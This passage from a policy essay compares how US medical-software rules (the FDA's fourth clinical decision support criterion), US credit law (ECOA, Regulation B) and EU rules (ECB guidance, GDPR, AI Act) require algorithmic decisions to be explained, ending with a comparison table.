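The genetic version might be more accurate, and its developer might be able to say exactly how much each variant added to the risk. It still wouldn't qualify for the medical exemption, which requires reasons that a professional can evaluate, because a doctor can't judge whether a variant is a sensible reason if medicine hasn't established its relevance. In credit, ECOA requires the stated reason to be true, so a lender may rely on the age of someone's car without showing why it matters, as long as it discloses that it did.

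London would object that a newly discovered genetic pattern might save lives before anyone understands it. But the developer can still sell the genetic version by following the rules for medical devices, which may include FDA review before sale. This seems sensible for a pattern that nobody can yet explain, since the developer can offer test results in place of an accepted reason.

The 24-hour version could use the same inputs and explain itself just as clearly, but the doctor would have less time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, because a doctor facing a time-critical decision may not be able to review the software's reasons independently. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. An explanation that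 is good enough for a routine appointment could therefore fail the criterion in an emergency room.

According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, developers can't tell what prediction period would keep the cardiovascular software exempt from review. Predicting ten-year risk presumably would, but it's unclear whether predicting risk over one week or one month would.

Some software can't qualify however well its developers explain it. The mammography software in the Swedish trial analyses images, so in the United States it would be a device even if radiologists could follow every step. Prescience, which warned anesthesiologists of low blood oxygen up to five minutes ahead, wouldn't qualify because it analysed continuous signals from monitors, and probably also because the doctors had so little time. Developers of such software have to satisfy the FDA under the device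 rules.

The fourth criterion therefore works more like a penalty on opaque models than a ban. A company can still choose an opaque model if it accepts FDA regulation, which it could avoid by choosing a model that doctors can check. Under the CFPB's 2022 reading, Regulation B works like a constraint, because no amount of testing makes up for a lender's failure to give the reasons for its decision.

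The exemption's weak point is the assumption that doctors will catch the software's mistakes. Software that meets the criteria can reach patients without the FDA reviewing its accuracy. In the experiment described earlier, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased advice. Those heat maps explained X-ray models, which can't qualify for the exemption, and doctors may do better with familiar inputs such as blood pressure. But the law requires only that the software be intended to let a doctor review its reasoning. Developers could get much better evidence by planting errors and testing whether doctors catch them.

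### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be satisfied | Kind of explanation | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The refused applicant, and a court if she sues | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Damages. On the reasoning of the withdrawn CFPB circular, the lender also can't use a model that makes accurate reasons impossible |
| SR 26-2 | The bank's own independent experts | No required kind; interpretability measures are one option | Nothing, unless the bank breaks the law or acts unsafely |
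| ECB guide to internal models | The ECB's supervisors | One that makes the model adequately explainable, with performance that justifies its complexity | The ECB can refuse to let the bank use the model to calculate capital |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The person assessed, and an authority or court if the company claims a trade secret | A concise, intelligible account of how the company actually used her data | Orders to explain, and fines |
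| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | The lender using the system, and the person affected | Output the lender can interpret, and the system's role in the decision | Fines |
| Fourth criterion for US medical software | The doctor using the software | Enough about the basis of a recommendation for her to review it independently | The software is a medical device and may need FDA review before sale |
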